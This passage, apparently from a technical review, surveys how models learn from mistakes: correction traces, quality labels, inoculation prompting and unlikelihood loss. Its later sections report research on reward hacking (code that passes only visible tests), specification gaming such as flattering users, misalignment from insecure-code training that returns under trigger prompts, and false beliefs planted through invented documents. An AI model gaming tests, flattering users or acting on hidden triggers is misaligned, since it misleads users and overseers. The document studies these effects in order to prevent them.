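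That is slightly above the 96.2% of a model pretrained on corrected mistakes from the start, but it took twice as many tokens in total. The difference largely disappeared when Ye and colleagues trained the other model on the same number of tokens. A model can therefore learn to correct its mistakes after clean pretraining, but the amount of training needed is closer to a second pretraining than to ordinary fine-tuning.

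Masking also mattered more in the LoRA runs than in pretraining. It raised average accuracy at every adapter size, by 5.3 points for the smallest and by slightly less than 1 point for the two largest. With full fine-tuning it made no difference. A small adapter may learn to make the inserted mistakes more easily than it learns to correct them. If so, training without masking would lead the model to make more mistakes without teaching it to correct them. Ye and colleagues report only accuracy for these runs, so this is a guess, but it is a reason to use masking with a small adapter.

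LoRA worked much better in another experiment. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, measured how often a model corrects an error that appears in its own answer compared with the same error in the user's message. If $a_{\text{own}}$ and $a_{\text{user}}$ are the shares of problems on which the model still reaches the right final answer, the "blind spot" is

$$1 - \frac{a_{\text{own}}}{a_{\text{user}}}$$

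The blind spot averaged 64.5% across 14 models that do not reason at length. Tsui then fine-tuned one of them, Llama-3.1-8B, on 5,306 short transcripts with many corrections, all generated by reasoning models. The model's blind spot shrank by 76.0%. The table shows the percentage of problems with a correct final answer.

| Test set | Error in own answer: before | After | Error in user's message: before | After |
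|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial questions | 13.6 | 61.9 | 79.7 | 67.8 |
| School maths | 1.9 | 36.3 | 65.2 | 55.6 |
| Harder maths | 2.0 | 23.2 | 18.1 | 29.5 |

Most of the change in the blind spot comes from the model getting better at correcting errors in its own answer. A smaller part comes from the denominator, accuracy on the user's errors, which fell on two of the three sets. On school maths the blind spot fell from 97% to 35%, but it would have fallen only to 44% if accuracy on the user's errors had stayed the same.

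Llama could probably correct these errors already. When Tsui added the word "Wait" after the error, without any training, the average blind spot of the 14 models shrank by 89.3%. The median example in several common fine-tuning sets contains no such correction words, while the medians in two large sets generated by reasoning models are 30 and 170. More than 98% of the transcripts that Tsui trained on were not about maths, yet the model improved on maths, which suggests that it learned a general habit of checking. By contrast, the models in Ye and colleagues' experiment had never seen a correction during pretraining, so they had no existing skill for a small adapter to trigger.

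Triggering a skill helps only with errors the model can recognise, which may be a small share of the errors it makes. Tsui wrote or selected the errors in the main test, and Llama had not made them. In a separate check, Tsui took errors that several models had made and left uncorrected, and showed them to the same models as if a user had written them. The models then reached the right answer in only 4.3% to 10.8% of cases. These figures are a minimum for the share of errors the models knew how to fix, since they may have missed some even in the user's message. Tsui did not run this check on the fine-tuned model, so the 76.0% does not show how many of its own mistakes it now corrects.

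### More attempts without more success

In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) measured models' attempts to correct themselves separately from whether those attempts succeeded. They pushed models off topic with activation steering, which adds a chosen pattern to a model's internal activations at every token. A model asked how to organise a closet might start writing about cooking. Occasionally, a model wrote something like "wait, that's not right" and started again.

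To teach this behaviour, they had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write answers in which it wanders off topic, admits it and then answers the question properly. In one example, an explanation of how to add fractions turns into a passage about Roman aqueducts. They masked the off-topic part and used LoRA to fine-tune Llama-3.1-8B on mixtures in which these answers made up between 10% and 90% of the data. They adjusted the strength of the steering for each trained model so that first attempts were about equally bad.

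The model restarted its answer more often when the training mixture contained more correction traces, but the share of restarts that improved the answer stayed flat. Instructing the larger Llama-3.3-70B to get back on track if it noticed itself going off topic had a similar effect. The share of answers with a restart rose from 7.4% to 31.7%, while restarts succeeded about as often as before.

The steering continued during the second attempt, so it may have limited the success rate in a way that this kind of training could not overcome. In another test, McKenzie and colleagues gave Llama-3.3-70B the beginning of one of its own off-topic answers and switched the steering off. About 95% of its restarts then improved the answer, compared with about 50% under steering. McKenzie and colleagues also did not train any model while steering it. The flat success rate is therefore weak evidence that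 models cannot learn to correct ordinary mistakes. It does show that a model that writes "wait" more often does not necessarily do better on the attempt that follows. Wu and colleagues found the same pattern in multiplication.

### Continuing from failed attempts

*Reflective Recovery* reports gains on ordinary benchmarks from training models to recover from their own failed attempts. The models were versions of Qwen with 7 and 14 billion parameters that already reasoned at length. They attempted each of 3,000 maths problems eight times. The procedure cut off each failed attempt at the halfway point, had the model continue from there five times, and kept the continuations that reached the right answer. A comparison model trained on the same number of ordinary successful attempts.

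With 6,000 transcripts in each training set, the 7B model scored 0.6 to 2.8 points higher on all seven benchmarks when trained on recoveries than when trained on successes. On AIME 2025, a difficult maths competition, it scored 30.0% before either kind of training, 34.7% after training on successes and 37.5% after training on recoveries. The 14B model scored 0.3 to 3.3 points higher with recoveries than with successes.

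The paper attributes this to learned recovery, but the two training sets differed in other ways. A problem that the model always solves produces no recoveries, so the recovery set presumably contained more hard problems. The first half of a failed attempt may also be correct, in which case the example teaches the model to finish a sound solution. As evidence that the model corrects itself more, the paper counts phrases. On AIME 2024, a model trained on 8,000 recoveries wrote "I was wrong" 88 times and "reconsider" 66 times, compared with 60 and 29 times for the model trained on successes. McKenzie and colleagues' result is a reason not to treat such phrases as successful corrections.

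*Reflective Recovery* also reports that its method keeps improving with more data, while the AIME 2025 score from training on successes fell from 35.3% to 30.0% as the number of transcripts rose from 8,000 to 10,000. Recovery training reached 43.3% at 10,000, but this depended on a second round of data, built from problems where the first attempt at recovery had failed. With first-round data alone, the score fell from 40.0% to 33.3% over the same range. The second round may have helped because its recoveries were harder. Mixing 4,000 successes with 6,000 recoveries worked at least as well as recoveries alone on four of five benchmarks, so a developer can use both.

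Some agent developers now collect corrections much as DAgger prescribes. *Xiaomi-GUI-0 Technical Report* (2026) describes an agent that operates phone apps. Human annotators replay its failed runs, find the critical wrong step, and supply the right action with an explanation. When the agent keeps scoring badly during a run, a stronger model takes over and demonstrates how to get back to the task from there. The agent completed 72.0% of tasks on the developers' own benchmark, which uses real phones. Its training also included two stages of reinforcement learning and much other data, so the score does not show how much the corrections contributed.

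### Why the experiments disagree

| Experiment | Source of mistakes in training | Kind of training | Mistakes in the test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | Program | Fine-tuning | Sibling model's | Poor recognition and correction |
| Ye and colleagues | Program | LoRA | Model's own | Little or no gain in accuracy |
| Ye and colleagues | Program | Full fine-tuning, as long as pretraining | Model's own | Accuracy up 5 points |
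| Kumar and colleagues, Pair-SFT | Model's own, collected once | Fine-tuning | Model's own | Few additional corrections |
| Tsui | Reasoning models | LoRA | Inserted | Many more corrections |
| McKenzie and colleagues | Another model, on request | LoRA | Caused by steering | More attempts, same success rate |
| *Reflective Recovery* | Model's own | Fine-tuning | Model's own | Accuracy up by up to 3 points over training on successes |

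Where the test's mistakes came from explains much of the pattern. The largest improvement, in Tsui's experiment, was on errors that the tested model had not made itself. Wu and colleagues' models also did well on inserted errors, and Kumar and colleagues' model did well on another model's programs.

The source of the mistakes in training has a less consistent effect. Ye and colleagues, like Wu and colleagues, inserted mistakes with a program, but their models still learned to correct mistakes. The difference may be due to the task, because a model that names a quantity too early can choose another from the problem text, while a model that gets a sum wrong has to redo the same sum and get a different result.

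The amount of training is another possible reason. Wu and colleagues trained for 10,000 batches of four examples, far less than a second pretraining. None of these experiments varied only the amount of data over that range, so longer training on inserted errors might have worked for them too. The nearest comparison comes from Tsui, who also tested an 8B Llama model that DeepSeek had trained on 600,000 reasoning transcripts. On school maths, it recovered from errors in its own answer 59.9% of the time, compared with 36.3% after training on 5,306 transcripts. On trivial questions, it recovered less often, 46.2% compared with 61.9%.

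The experiments also measure different things. A model can flag more mistakes without fixing more of them, as McKenzie and colleagues' model did. Its second answers can improve mainly because it changes fewer correct first answers, as happened with the models that Kumar and colleagues trained. The higher final accuracy that *Reflective Recovery* reports could come from better first attempts. To show that correction traces teach recovery, an experiment would have to give the trained model its own recent mistakes, count how many it flags and how many it fixes, and report its first-attempt error rate separately.

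## Can the model be told which examples are bad?

In negative-example conditioning, a developer keeps a mistake in the loss but labels it as bad, then uses the model only with the label for good work. Agents trained this way on failed runs solved more tasks than agents trained on successes alone. They also made more faulty tool calls, because the label prevented only a little over a third of the extra errors caused by training on failed runs.

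### How a label changes what the model learns

The developer adds a label $z$, such as "good" or "bad", to the prompt of each example and runs ordinary SFT, so the model learns $p(y \mid x, z)$, the probability of a response $y$ given the task $x$ and the label. At use, the developer always writes "good". For a model that fits its data perfectly, Bayes' rule gives the result:

$$p(y \mid x, \text{good}) = p(y \mid x)\,\frac{p(\text{good} \mid x, y)}{p(\text{good} \mid x)}$$

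The teacher in the earlier example makes an error in 30 of 1,000 examples of a step. If the developer labels those 30 as bad and the other 970 as good, $p(\text{good} \mid x, y)$ is 0 for the error and 1 for everything else, and $p(\text{good} \mid x)$ is 0.97. Under the good label, the probability of the error falls to zero and the other options share its 3%, which is the same result as masking the 30 errors. A model that kept what it learned under each label completely separate would therefore learn nothing about good first attempts from the bad examples.

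Bad examples may also help the model write better text under the good label, because the same weights produce the text under both labels. Suppose the agent in the running example finds the faulty function but writes a fix that fails. From this example, labelled bad, the model still learns how to search a project, how to word a request to the file viewer and what an error message looks like, and it can use these skills under the good label. But mistakes can carry over in the same way. Early in training, the label may have little effect on the model's output, so an example that contains an error makes that error more probable under both labels. The model needs more examples to learn to distinguish the labels.

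The label must also come before the mistake. In a correction trace, the agent requests line 381 of a file, then remarks that the file is shorter than it had assumed. The remark marks the request as wrong, but the model has to predict the request before it reads the remark.

Labeling the whole transcript does not help with this mistake either. The run passes its tests, so the developer labels it good, and the model learns to request line 381 when given the "good" label, which is the label it will be given in use.

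A model can learn something from failures. *Unearthing Gems from Stones* (2025) fine-tuned a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on 19,000 reasoning answers that were all wrong. On AIME 2024, the tuned model scored 31.67 percentage points higher than the standard instruction-tuned version, which scored 10%. Training on the same number of right answers to the same problems gave results 5 to 10 points better than training on the wrong ones.

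Bad examples can also teach a model to tell right answers from plausible wrong ones. In *How much do LLMs learn from negative examples?*, Hamdan and Yuret (2025) studied multiple-choice questions with a model that scores answers by a ratio of likelihoods. Training on wrong answers, especially near misses, made plausible wrong answers less likely, while training on right answers alone had little such effect. Plain conditioning doesn't compare good and bad examples in this way, but a developer can add a comparison when the model is in use, as some robot builders do.

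### From control codes to quality tags

The idea is older than language-model agents. CTRL, a language model from 2019, learned from text that began with a control code for the type of text, and users could choose a type by writing its code. Decision Transformer, published in 2021, applied the same idea to recorded behaviour in games and simulated robots. It learned to predict the next action from the situation and the total reward that followed. To use it, the developer specified a high total. However, the total doesn't show whether success came from skill or luck, so an agent that guesses the end of a file and happens to pass the tests would get full marks.

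*Chain of Hindsight Aligns Language Models with Feedback* (2023) put a good and a bad answer to the same question, labelled as such, into a single training example. *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (Korbak, Shi and colleagues, 2023) used labels during pretraining. A reward model, which estimates how acceptable people would find a text, scored the training data, and the language model learned to predict text given its score. This reduced undesirable output by up to a factor of ten, both without a prompt and with prompts chosen to provoke it. The model did as well on ordinary tasks as one pretrained without scores, and it met human preferences much better than one pretrained normally and then fine-tuned on feedback.

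Korbak's thesis, *Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024), ranks this method first among five ways of using such scores, with two exceptions. Models trained with a loss that lowers the probability of bad text were better at resisting attempts to provoke toxic output, and removing bad text gave better results on HumanEval, the set of short programming problems.

More recent work on pretraining suggests that fine-grained labels help more than coarse ones. In *Beyond URLs* (2025), a model trained with a fine-grained quality score before each document needed 60 billion tokens to match a model trained on 100 billion without scores. Coarse labels in the same position made no noticeable difference.

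*Introspective X Training* (2026) compared labelling with filtering. Models trained on labelled text of every quality did better than models trained only on the top one, two or three tiers, also with labels. When the trained models were used, prompting with any quality label except "low" worked better than giving no label, and "medium-high" worked best. The highest label marks the text that the scorer rated best, which need not be the most useful text for the task. The paper also notes that filtering works well when the aim is to suppress an ability, so a developer who wants a model never to do something has less reason to keep examples of it.

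*Safety Pretraining* (2025) used its tag as a warning rather than as a request for good text. The researchers inserted a special token at random positions in unsafe text, making up 5% of its length, and never put it in safe text. While the model writes, the software compares several possible continuations and avoids those in which the model is likely to produce the tag next.

### Labels on failed agent runs

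In *Learning From Failure*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) tested whether a model can learn from an agent's successful and failed runs when the prompt labels which is which. GPT-3.5 attempted about 7,000 school maths problems three times each, using a calculator, and a program labelled each run by its final answer. The researchers added "Please generate a solution that correctly answers the question" to the problem in each successful run, and replaced "correctly" with "incorrectly" in failed runs. They then fine-tuned Llama 2 models on the runs, with only the agent's own text as targets, and always used the "correctly" prompt in testing. They call this method negative-aware training (NAT).

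The table gives average accuracy, in per cent, on four sets of maths problems. The last two columns are for models that also trained on 10,000 failed runs.

| Model and number of successful runs | Successes only | Failures added, no label | Failures added, labelled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, 2,000 | 55.9 | 63.4 | 64.6 |
| 7B, 5,000 | 64.2 | 65.0 | 67.4 |
| 13B, 2,000 | 65.2 | 66.5 | 67.7 |
| 13B, 5,000 | 70.8 | 69.1 | 71.3 |

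In the first row, adding failed runs without the label raised accuracy by 7.5 points, and the label added just over one more. With a larger model and more successful runs, adding failed runs lowered accuracy by 1.7 points without the label and raised it by 0.5 with it. The label added between about 1 and 2.5 points throughout. Failed runs mainly substitute for successful ones that the developer does not have, and the label limits the damage they do.

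The results were similar on StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that the agent researched with a search tool. The 7B model scored 55.4% when trained on 1,000 successes alone. Adding 500 failures to the training data raised the score to 62.4% when the failures were unlabelled and 65.8% when they were labelled.

A later version of *NAT* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2025) compared the method with others on the maths problems, using different training settings. The 7B model averaged 51.0% when trained on successes only, 54.9% with unlabelled failures added and 55.9% with labels. Chain of Hindsight, which needs a success and a failure for the same question, scored 50.1%. Agent data often lack such pairs.

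Wang and colleagues tested whether the model used the meaning of the label by swapping the two prompts, so that successes were paired with the request for an incorrect solution and failures with the request for a correct one. They also tried labels with no relevant meaning.

| Labels, with the one for successes first | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Two random strings | 64.04 |
| "Good" and "bad" | 63.91 |
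| "Correct" and "incorrect" | 63.55 |
| The same pair, swapped | 63.33 |
| "A" and "B" | 63.15 |

The meaning of the labels made no visible difference to the scores. With thousands of examples of each kind, the model can learn from the data what a label stands for, even if its wording means the opposite. The scores are close to the 63.4% that the 7B model reached with 2,000 successes and unlabelled failures. If the test used the same data, adding labels of any kind raised the score by less than a point.

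**How much leaked.** Wang and colleagues also counted how often the 7B models called the calculator incorrectly on one of the test sets.

| Training | Accuracy | Faulty tool calls | Faulty calls in the training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successes only | 35.6% | 3.58% | 4.01% |
| Failures added, no label | 44.4% | 10.47% | 15.33% |
| Failures added, labelled | 46.9% | 7.90% | 15.33% |

The label only partly separated the two kinds of run. With complete separation, the last model should have made faulty calls at about the rate found in successful runs, 4%, but it made them almost twice as often. Compared with unlabelled training, the label removed 2.6 of the 6.9 percentage points that the failures had added to the rate. The model was still the most accurate of the three, which Wang and colleagues attribute to better reasoning between the calls. Because task success and the rate of mistakes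 rose together, measuring success alone would have missed the increase in faulty calls.

Labels worked less well when the failed runs were of lower quality. When a fine-tuned Llama 2 7B generated the failed runs instead of GPT-3.5, adding them with labels lowered average accuracy compared with training on successes alone, from 55.9% to 52.7% with 2,000 successes and from 64.2% to 58.0% with 5,000. The labels therefore did not keep the bad examples fully separate from the good ones, so labeling failures does not always make them safe to train on.

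Finer labels helped a little. On HotpotQA, where the agent has to combine facts from several searches, Wang and colleagues used one prompt for partly right answers and another for mostly wrong ones. The share of exactly right answers rose from 28.8% to 29.8% for the 7B model and from 28.4% to 29.6% for the 13B model. In a smaller test with 500 successes, the model trained with a single label for failures got worse when the number of failures rose from 500 to 1,000, while the model trained with two kept improving.

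### Labelling steps instead of runs

Many of the steps in a failed run are good, but a bad label on the whole run applies to them too. *TRACE* (2026) gives each turn of a run a credit based on whether it brought the agent nearer to the right answer. In one failed web search, the credits were +1.47, +0.13, +1.49, 0, −4.83 and −0.78. The first three turns found what the agent needed to answer correctly, but in the fifth it mistook an echo of its own query for a result. Its final answer was a phrase from the question.

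Robotics researchers now put the label on individual actions. Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025), in *π\*0.6*, describe a robot model from the company Physical Intelligence that folds laundry, assembles boxes and makes espresso. A second model, the value function, looks at the camera images and estimates how many steps remain until the task is done. Each step costs one point and a failed attempt costs a large penalty, so the value $V$ is roughly minus the number of remaining steps. The advantage of an action is how much better things went over the next $N$ steps than the value function had expected:

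$$A_t = \sum_{t'=t}^{t+N-1} r_{t'} + V(o_{t+N}) - V(o_t)$$

Here $r_{t'}$ is the reward at step $t'$ and $o_t$ is what the robot observes at time $t$. If the advantage exceeds a threshold, the words "Advantage: positive" appear in the model's input just before the action. Otherwise, the words are "Advantage: negative".

The same rule would separate the two requests in the running example, even though the run succeeds. Suppose $N$ is 1 and the agent is ten steps from the end. A request for lines 345 to 380 takes one step and leaves nine, so its advantage is −1 − 9 + 10 = 0. The request for lines 345 to 381 also takes one step but still leaves ten, so its advantage is −1. With a threshold between the two, the model learns the mistaken request under the negative label and the corrected one under the positive label. A lucky guess would still get a positive label, because it brings the agent nearer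 to the end.

When a person took over the robot to correct it, Amin and colleagues always labelled the person's actions as positive, on the assumption that experts correct well. They also left the label out at random during training, so that the model could act with or without it. This makes it possible to exaggerate the difference between the two when the robot is in use:

$$\hat\pi(a \mid o) \propto \pi(a \mid o)\left(\frac{\pi(a \mid \text{positive}, o)}{\pi(a \mid o)}\right)^{\beta}$$

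With $\beta = 1$ this is ordinary conditioning. If an error has a probability of 3% without the label and 1% with it, setting $\beta = 2$ reduces the probability to about 0.3%. Raising $\beta$ can strengthen a contrast that the model has not fully learned from the label, but Amin and colleagues warn that high values can make the robot's movements too aggressive. They mostly kept $\beta$ at 1 and adjusted the threshold instead.

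Training with these labels on the robot's own attempts and on human corrections more than doubled the number of espressos made and difficult garments folded per hour, and roughly halved the failures. Part of that improvement must come from the additional data. Amin and colleagues also trained on the same data with PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning method, and report that training with labels worked significantly better. In *ROVE* (2026), a humanoid robot trained with similar two-valued labels did better than one trained with SFT, even when both were trained only on demonstrations.

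Applying this to language agents requires a value function that distinguishes useful searches from wasted ones. Step-level masking requires the same difficult judgement.

*AgentHER* (Ding, 2026) changes the task instead of labelling the run as bad. An agent that failed to do what the user asked has often done something else correctly. Language models identify what it did and rewrite the request to match, so the run becomes a good example of a different task. The run that finds the faulty function but not the fix could become an example of finding the function. On two benchmarks for web browsing and tool use, models trained with these runs did 7.6% to 11.4% better than models trained on successes alone. Relabelling 3,000 runs cost $2.98. The method makes use of the good steps in failed runs, but any mistakes in those runs remain as training targets, in examples now treated as good.

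### Asking for the mistake

Inoculation prompting also changes the request to fit the response, but it is meant for responses that show behaviour the developer does not want. The developer requests that behaviour in the training prompt, then removes the request when the model is used. Two groups developed the idea at the same time.

In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on maths answers written in Spanish and in capital letters, and the model learned both habits. When they began every training prompt with "You always speak in Spanish", the trained model answered unrelated questions in English, though still often in capitals. In a second test, half the training answers were in Spanish and half in French, and they added the instruction only to the Spanish half. The model then answered in French, whereas it chose Spanish about 60% of the time when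 trained without the instruction.

Their explanation is that the instruction makes the habit less surprising. As with the student and teacher above, surprising examples push the model harder. If the model would answer in Spanish 1% of the time without the instruction and 95% of the time with it, the push toward Spanish falls from 0.99 to 0.05. The capitals are as surprising as before, so the model still learns them.

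The meaning of the prompt matters here. Tan and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on code with hidden security flaws, which normally makes a model behave badly on unrelated subjects too. Prompts that described the assistant as malicious, or as one whose code often has a subtle error, largely prevented this wider bad behavior. A nearly identical prompt that didn't mention errors failed to prevent it, as did a meaningless string.

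A difference in training data could explain why this seems to contradict the result with random strings in *Learning From Failure*. Wang and colleagues labeled good and bad runs differently, so the model could learn the difference from the data. In the insecure-code data, every example is bad and carries the same prompt, so the data don't show what the model should do without the prompt. The model must have learned what the prompt means beforehand. Another experiment by Tan and colleagues fits this account. They first taught a Qwen model that an assistant called Bob speaks Spanish, and afterwards "You are Bob" worked as an inoculation against Spanish. A similar association between Alice and capital letters worked less well.

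In a separate paper with the same main title, *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model can still learn a skill from such data. They trained Qwen 2 7B on programming solutions that all cheated by returning the one value the visible test expected. The training prompts asked for this, for example by requesting code that passes the visible test and fails on any other input. With two of the four prompts of this kind, the model wrote more correct solutions after training than before, even though every training solution was wrong. It had presumably learned to follow instructions and write valid Python. Unrelated instructions, such as not to use C#, worked much worse.

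A prompt that produces more of the bad behaviour before training usually prevents more of it afterwards. The correlation was between 0.57 and 0.90 in four of the five cases Wichers and colleagues examined. In the fifth, no prompt made Qwen 2 cheat before training, yet the prompts still reduced cheating afterwards. The prompts could have made cheating more likely without making it common enough to appear in samples, but it is not settled whether they work by making the bad behaviour in the training data less surprising.

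The method is also sensitive to wording. The prompt "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked far better than "Respond as if the above solution is correct" at stopping a model from learning to agree with users' wrong answers. The method can also fail when the prompt does not elicit the behavior it asks for. In *Inoculation Adapters* (2026), prompts that asked for harmful advice often did not produce it, perhaps because the models refused.

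For ordinary slips, inoculation would mean telling the agent during training that, for example, it often asks for lines past the end of a file. None of these experiments tried that. A developer would not need to find the slips, since the same prompt can go on every transcript. Wichers and colleagues found no significant loss in performance on the intended tasks when they added the prompts to clean data, although in one of two tests the model became worse at following instructions. However, the developer must know in advance which kinds of slip to describe.

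*Recontextualization Mitigates Specification Gaming Without Modifying the Specification* adapts the idea to training in which the model writes its own examples. The model first responds to a prompt that discourages the bad behaviour. It is then trained on that response as if it had been given a prompt that permits the behaviour. The first prompt makes bad examples rarer, and the second weakens what the model learns from those that remain. The paper reports that this reduced four kinds of gaming, including writing code to pass incorrect tests and flattering the user.

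### When the bad behaviour returns

A model trained on labelled bad examples can still produce the bad behaviour, so the developer relies on nobody asking for it. Wichers and colleagues found that inoculation made two of their six models more willing to follow a request for the bad behaviour. More seriously, the model may treat an innocent prompt as such a request.

Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, tested this with training data that included 90 answers fitting Hitler's biography, all in a distinctive format. After training without an inoculation prompt, GPT-4.1 gave its name as Hitler in 31% of answers when a question used that format. They then trained ten models with the inoculation prompt "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". When tested without a system prompt, seven of the ten gave that name at most 1% of the time. With the training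 prompt, the models gave it in nearly all answers. The behaviour also returned under "When roleplaying, be funny!", in up to 90% of answers for some models and in none for others. It returned even under "Never adopt any unexpected characters".

A prompt that forbids the behaviour may also trigger it, because it shares most of its words with the prompt that asks for it, and the model had no training examples from which to learn that "never" changes what should follow. Tan and colleagues saw the same effect in their insecure-code model, which could still give harmful answers when the system prompt was "You write secure code". If a developer has inoculated an agent against making requests past the end of a file, telling the agent never to make them might bring them back.

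How far this goes depends on the prompt and the data. With a different inoculation prompt, the Hitler answers returned only under prompts very close to it. Dubiński and colleagues also trained GPT-4.1 to give wrong answers to trivia questions under a prompt that asked for them, and counted harmful answers to unrelated questions. Under the training prompt, 21.6% of answers were harmful if another model had written the training examples, and 11.6% if GPT-4.1 had written them itself. With the examples GPT-4.1 had written, prompts with a harmless or opposite meaning no longer triggered harmful answers. Training on a model's own text also helped DeepSeek-V3.1 but not Qwen3-32B. In further tests on those two models, the number of harmful answers increased with how surprising the training text was to the model, as the explanation from surprise predicts.

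A model can also use facts outside the context in which it learned them. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B on 40,000 invented documents that treated a false claim as true, for example that cakes bake at 450°F rather than 350°F. They began each document with a special tag, which they masked from the loss, and mixed in an equal number of ordinary web pages. The tag and the web pages kept the model from bringing up the claim in unrelated conversations. But even without the tag, the model used the claim in ordinary tasks, such as writing software for an oven, and defended it when challenged.

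After training, Slocum and colleagues told the models that their fine-tuning had included something false and asked them to reason from first principles, but for most kinds of claim this reduced the models' belief only slightly. The tag used in training did not indicate that the documents were false, so the experiment does not show whether a label such as "false" would have worked better.

*Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) proposes a remedy for prompts that trigger the unwanted habit by accident. Only examples that show the habit get the inoculation prompt. The clean examples are split about equally between neutral prompts, unrelated statements, prompts that ask for the opposite in positive terms, and prompts that quote the inoculation prompt and tell the model not to follow it. The model thus trains on clean responses to prompts that might otherwise trigger the habit, and the paper reports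 that fewer prompts do so. But the developer has to know which examples are clean, and inoculation was supposed to make that unnecessary.

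## Can training push the model away from the mistake?

Masking keeps training from reinforcing a mistake, but a student model that already makes the mistake may keep making it. A developer can instead add a loss that lowers the mistake's probability. This penalty works best on mistakes the model often makes, at points where it already gives good alternatives a reasonable probability. In other cases, the penalty can replace one mistake with another or even make the right answer less likely.

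### The unlikelihood loss

The best-known penalty comes from Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Text Degeneration with Unlikelihood Training*. For an error $e$ after the context $x$, the unlikelihood loss is

$$-\log\big(1 - p(e \mid x)\big)$$

One way to push the model away from a mistake is to add a penalty, multiplied by a weight $\alpha$, to the ordinary loss. The penalty is zero when the model never makes the mistake and grows as the mistake becomes more probable.

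A model gives every token a raw score, called a logit, and the software turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating them and rescaling the results so they sum to one. A training step on the unlikelihood loss lowers the error's logit in proportion to its probability $p_e$. It raises the logit of every other token $j$ in proportion to

$$p_e \cdot \frac{p_j}{1-p_e}$$

The fraction is token $j$'s share of the probability not assigned to the error. Tokens that are already probable therefore gain the most, whether they are correct or not.

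Suppose the agent in the running example has written "345 to", and the next line number can only be 380, which is right, or 381 or 400, which are both wrong. The table shows the effect of applying the penalty to 381, with a step size of 1 and logits that training can adjust directly.

| Training steps | 381 (penalised) | 380 (right) | 400 (wrong) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.100 | 0.400 |
| 1 | 0.300 | 0.109 | 0.591 |
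| 2 | 0.203 | 0.104 | 0.693 |
| 3 | 0.150 | 0.098 | 0.752 |

The first step lowers the probability of 381 by 0.20, and 95% of that probability moves to 400. After three steps, the right answer, 380, is less probable than at the start. But if 380 had started at 0.40 and 400 at 0.10, the same first step would have raised the probability of 380 to 0.59.

The ordinary loss can help if the data also contain a clean example with 380 as the target. One step on the ordinary loss alone takes the probabilities of 381, 380 and 400 to 0.37, 0.30 and 0.33. One step on both losses together takes them to 0.21, 0.32 and 0.47. The penalty makes 381 much less probable but barely raises the probability of 380, and 400 ends up more probable than it was before the step. A correction trace does not have 380 as the target at this point, because the text that follows $x$ is the error.

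### Repetition, the original use

Welleck and colleagues wanted to stop language models from repeating themselves. They trained a model on Wikipedia articles and had it continue passages with greedy decoding. In its continuations, 44.2% of four-word sequences were duplicates, compared with 0.6% in human text.

They first penalised, at each position, every word already in the context except the actual next word. This reduced the share of duplicates to 28.3%. They then let the model write its own continuations and penalised only the words in phrases it had repeated. After 1,500 further updates, split about evenly between this method and the earlier one, the share was 5.8%. The model still predicted ordinary text almost as well as one trained without penalties, with a perplexity of 26.7 compared with 25.6 (lower is better).

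Penalising the model's own repetitions was the more efficient method. It reduced duplicates to 13.7% when applied to the ordinary model, without the first kind of penalty. These repetitions are on-policy errors, so every penalty targets a mistake the model actually makes.

*Implicit Unlikelihood Training* (Lagutin, Gavrilov and Kalaidin, 2021) combined unlikelihood training with reinforcement learning that rewarded texts with few duplicates. In one set of runs with a small GPT-2, the share of duplicates under greedy decoding fell from 5.6% with unlikelihood training alone to between 0.5% and 0.9%. The reward depends on the whole text, so the developer does not need to list the tokens to avoid.

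As a side effect, the loss raises the logits of irrelevant tokens, which are neither right nor penalised, like 400 in the example. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) derived this from the loss's gradient in *A Simple Contrastive Learning Objective for Alleviating Neural Text Degeneration*. The loss can even raise the logit of a token it is meant to lower. If it penalises two tokens with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.1, the second token's own penalty lowers its logit by 0.1, but the penalty on the first raises it by 0.15.

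Jiang and colleagues instead compared the penalised tokens directly with the correct one, leaving all other logits alone. In GPT-2, this reduced duplicates to 0.8%, versus 14.4% with unlikelihood training. But perplexity on short passages rose from 26.0 to 64.0, so the model became much worse at predicting them.

A token's probability can change even when its logit doesn't. In the three-token example, one step of this comparison takes the probability of 381 to 0.26 and that of 380 to 0.27, but 400 still rises to 0.47 because the total used for rescaling has shrunk.

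### Why a penalty is harder to place than a mask

Most of a flawed step is usually correct. For example, the request for lines 345 to 381 has the right tool, file and first line, and only the last line number is wrong. Masking the whole request discards some good examples, whereas penalizing all of it trains the model not to open the file.

The amount of damage depends on the form of the penalty. The table compares how strongly three losses push down the logit of a penalised token with probability $p$.

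| Loss | Push | At $p = 0.95$ | At $p = 0.30$ | At $p = 0.01$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary loss with its sign reversed, $\log p$ | $1-p$ | 0.05 | 0.70 | 0.99 |
| Unlikelihood, $-\log(1-p)$ | $p$ | 0.95 | 0.30 | 0.01 |
| Linear, $p$ | $p(1-p)$ | 0.05 | 0.21 | 0.01 |

Reversing the sign of the ordinary loss is the simplest way to push the model away from a mistake, and the least stable. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) prove in *RIFT* that the reversed loss has no lower bound. Training can always reduce it further by making an already improbable answer even less probable, so the push away from that answer does not weaken.

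The reversed loss harms other tokens. Suppose the wrong answer 381 is already down to a probability of 0.01, while the right answer, 380, is at 0.29 and another wrong answer, 400, is at 0.70. One more step on the reversed loss lowers 380 to 0.22 and raises 400 to 0.78. The same step on the unlikelihood loss changes each probability by about 0.001 or less.

When training penalises a token, the probability it loses goes mainly to the most probable alternative. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) calls this the squeezing effect. The remaining alternatives also lose probability, and they lose more when the penalised token was already improbable. *SPS* (2026) extends the argument from single tokens to whole sequences. The effect is especially dangerous when a developer penalises mistakes in another model's transcripts, because the model being trained may have been unlikely to make many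 of them.

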